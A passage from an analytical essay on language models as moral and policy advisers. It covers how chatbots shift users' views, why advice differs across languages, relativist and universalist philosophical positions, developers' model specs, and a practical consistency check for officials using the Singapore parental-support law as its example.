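| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Compulsory organ donation | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Legal, regulated prostitution | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| Any method of interrogating terrorists, including torture | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Government surveillance | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 | −0.24 |
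| Legal assisted dying | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Ban on most private gun ownership | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Death penalty | −0.20 (not significant) | −0.30 |

The chatbot that argued from consequences had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

These figures are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral judgement. They rely on the assumption that a higher D score itself makes people oppose a policy, and they aren't raw differences between the groups. The researchers suggest that people who focus on moral rules see approving anything new as risky. But D rises whenever someone answers "no" more often, so the rule-based chatbot may instead have put people in the habit of saying no. That would explain why support fell for both abortion rights and torture.

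### When inconsistent advice matters

If nobody followed a model's advice, its inconsistency would be mostly a technical fault. Once people do follow it, the harm depends on both how much the advice varies and how much it influences them. As an invented example, suppose a model supports a congestion charge in 90% of its English answers and 50% of its Swedish ones, and that a supportive answer leaves readers 6 points more favourable than an opposing one. Then the model opens a gap between English and Swedish readers of:

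(0.90 − 0.50) × 6 = 2.4 points

Nothing about the charge justifies that gap. Random inconsistency would largely cancel out across a city, but each resident's view would still depend partly on which answer they happened to get.

Making the model consistent would remove the gap between languages, but the advice could still be wrong. If the model opposed a good charge in every language, it would push all its readers toward the wrong view. The influence may be smaller in ordinary use, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that conversations without instructions to persuade had no detectable effect on attitudes.

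### Should the law make people support their parents?

A 1995 law in Singapore lets parents aged 60 or over who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their children. Swedish law puts no such duty on adult children, and local authorities provide care for older people. An official in each country might ask a model whether the law should require adult children to support their parents.

Labat and colleagues found that language affected models' answers about a duty to care for sick parents far more than their answers about sex discrimination. Whether this variation is a fault depends on what people want from advice.

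One view is that the model should apply the same judgement everywhere. Hare's argument for treating like cases alike supports this, but it doesn't require the same law in both countries. A model could hold that the law should make children pay to support parents who would otherwise be destitute, if the children can afford it. That principle supports such a law where pensions are very low, and makes it unnecessary where the state already meets the need.

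Someone has to choose the principle, and Lyu and colleagues ask who that should be. Their results make the question pressing, because a developer that settles on one principle may spread it among millions of people. A defender of the single standard can reply that the developer has to choose anyway, since "follow local opinion" is also a principle applied worldwide. People can at least inspect a principle such as "only if the parents are destitute", and an official who thinks it too harsh on the parents can object and ask for a new argument.

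### Following local norms

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that judgements about what a person morally ought to do make sense only in relation to an agreement, often unspoken, that the person shares with others. On this relativist view, a model that applies Swedish expectations to a family in Singapore gets the family's obligations wrong.

James Rachels objected in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* that if a society's norms decide what is right, anyone who wants to reform them is wrong by definition. A woman whose father abandoned her when she was a child might object when he asks her to pay for his care. A model's reply that most people in her country believe in supporting parents would not address her complaint.

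Michael Walzer offers an answer in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), where he argues that critics can appeal to values their own society already holds. The woman can say that the duty rests on gratitude for an upbringing, and that she never received one. Singapore's law allows for this argument, because its tribunal can reduce or reject a claim from a parent who abandoned, abused or neglected the child.

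That answer works better for a person who knows the society than for a language model. Models' answers in Hindi were closer to German survey responses than to Indian ones, so a model that tries to follow Indian norms on family duty may get them wrong. It would also have to decide whose norms count when parents and their adult children disagree.

### Leaving the judgement to the user

The model could instead set out the considerations and let the official decide. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed something close to this, an AI that helps people apply their own moral standards. This approach respects the user's right to decide and suits an official who has to answer to voters for the decision.

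OpenAI gives a related reason in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obeying instructions, but the same worry applies to a model that gives moral verdicts to the public.

On support for parents, a useful list would include Jane English's argument in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that grown children don't owe their parents a debt. She thought their duties come from friendship with their parents, which a law can't create. The list would also need the cost of care, the state of pensions and the fact that a legal duty is hardest on families with little money.

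But a list of considerations can steer people too. In another part of the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people discussed obscure political topics with the chatbot. The neutral version refused to take a side on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. Lists also leave out considerations, as the five models in *Argument Collapse* did even when the researchers asked for variety.

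Neither problem is decisive. Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, so the effect might have come from learning about an unfamiliar topic, whatever the source. A user can also ask what a list has left out, which is harder when the AI gives only a verdict. The bigger drawback is that an official who asks for a recommendation may get four paragraphs of considerations and no help weighing them.

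The most defensible policy advice seems to be a conditional recommendation that states its principle. The model could advise both officials that, if the aim is to prevent poverty in old age, a legal duty makes sense only where public support falls short, and then apply that to each country's figures. An official who bases the duty on gratitude or friendship can substitute that principle and see whether the conclusion changes. This keeps the judgement the same for like cases and makes the choice of values visible. Local opinion still matters as evidence of whether people would accept the law.

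### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Two of these values support different answers on whether advice should vary. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care as including following relevant social and professional norms. Human agency is a reason to leave the judgement to the official, while care gives the model some reason to fit its advice to the country. Under a new subsection, models should also use context to work out what people want, which could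 include guessing a country from the language of a question.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the spec, encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets the clearest limit on local variation. It ranks its instructions by authority. Hints in the context can override "guidelines", the lowest rank, so a model may adjust its style for a Swedish user without an explicit request. Local adaptation must not override any higher-ranked instruction, except to comply with the law. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new one philosophically and practically similar. Mowshowitz also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so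 don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update is directly relevant to the Gothenburg resident who wants a defence of the charge "since most of us take the train".

Anthropic also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution, but its own analysis found that the values Claude expresses still vary by language.

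A developer's stated aims are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on 300,000 scenarios in which principles conflict, and at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of them. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the Spec of the time. In scenarios where models disagreed strongly, all five frequently broke it, at 5 to 13 times the usual rate. Some of the Spec's principles contradicted each other in those scenarios, so no model could have followed them all.

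Developers have consulted the public, though not evenly. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries review how its models answered questions involving values. About a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their views in their own language, but they all had to read English, which left out people who use a chatbot only in Hindi or Arabic.

### Giving the right answer for the right reason

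*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations.

Suppose a country has almost no pensions, and two models both recommend a law on supporting elderly parents. One recommends it because pensions are so scarce, and the other because the question was in Chinese. Their answers are equally good, but only the first model is likely to change its recommendation if the government introduces a decent pension.

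Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose answers given for bad reasons, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of good reasons. For the law on parents, an adversarial test might change the language and check that the recommendation stays the same, while a confirmatory test might change the pension and check that the recommendation changes in response. They also argue that moral pluralism, the existence of many reasonable moral outlooks, calls for a new standard for AI used worldwide. UAB, the university where one co-author works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision for which AI should first show competence.

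Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, identify a related weakness in existing tests. Most give the model a scenario with the morally relevant facts already picked out, and few check whether it notices that a fact is missing. An official asking about parents will probably leave out the pension figures, and a competent adviser would ask for them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise warn that existing evaluations may not measure the moral reasoning that advisers need.

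### A check for policy advice

Someone using a model for policy advice can run a small version of these tests. For the law on supporting parents, it would go like this:

1. Reword the question. Ask once whether the law should "require children to support" their parents and once whether it should "force children to pay for" them. *Framing Matters* found that value-laden retellings changed decisions much more often than plain paraphrases did.
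2. Ask in a second language, and tell the model to reason in that language too. Li and colleagues found that, on average, the reasoning language affected overall blame more than the language of the dilemma did.
3. Swap the sponsor. Present the proposal as the government's, then as the opposition's. Chupilkin found that naming a different country as sponsor changed most models' scores for the same policy. Whether domestic parties have the same effect is a guess.
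4. State the local facts, such as the size of the basic pension and the cost of care. Then change one and see whether the argument changes. The support for this step is mixed. In the study by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, two of the four models hardly changed their budgets between Spain and Germany.
5. Name the principle, for example that nobody should be destitute in old age. Han and colleagues' business assistant applied written policies about equally well in Korean and English, but the older GPT-4 was much less reliable in Hindi, so it is worth checking that the answer actually uses the principle.

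Rewording, translating and swapping the sponsor should normally leave the recommendation unchanged, unless the sponsor's record is relevant. But a single changed answer proves little. If a model changes its verdict 8% of the time when it sees the identical question again, and the three comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one change from repetition alone is:

1 − 0.92³ = 22%

The user should therefore ask each version several times before blaming the wording or the language.

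No study has tested the whole procedure. The results that support it come from different models and tasks, and some of the models are several years old. A trial could have a group of officials draft advice with a model, give half of them the check, and have local experts count the false premises left in each draft. It should also record how long the check takes, because officials with a deadline may skip it.
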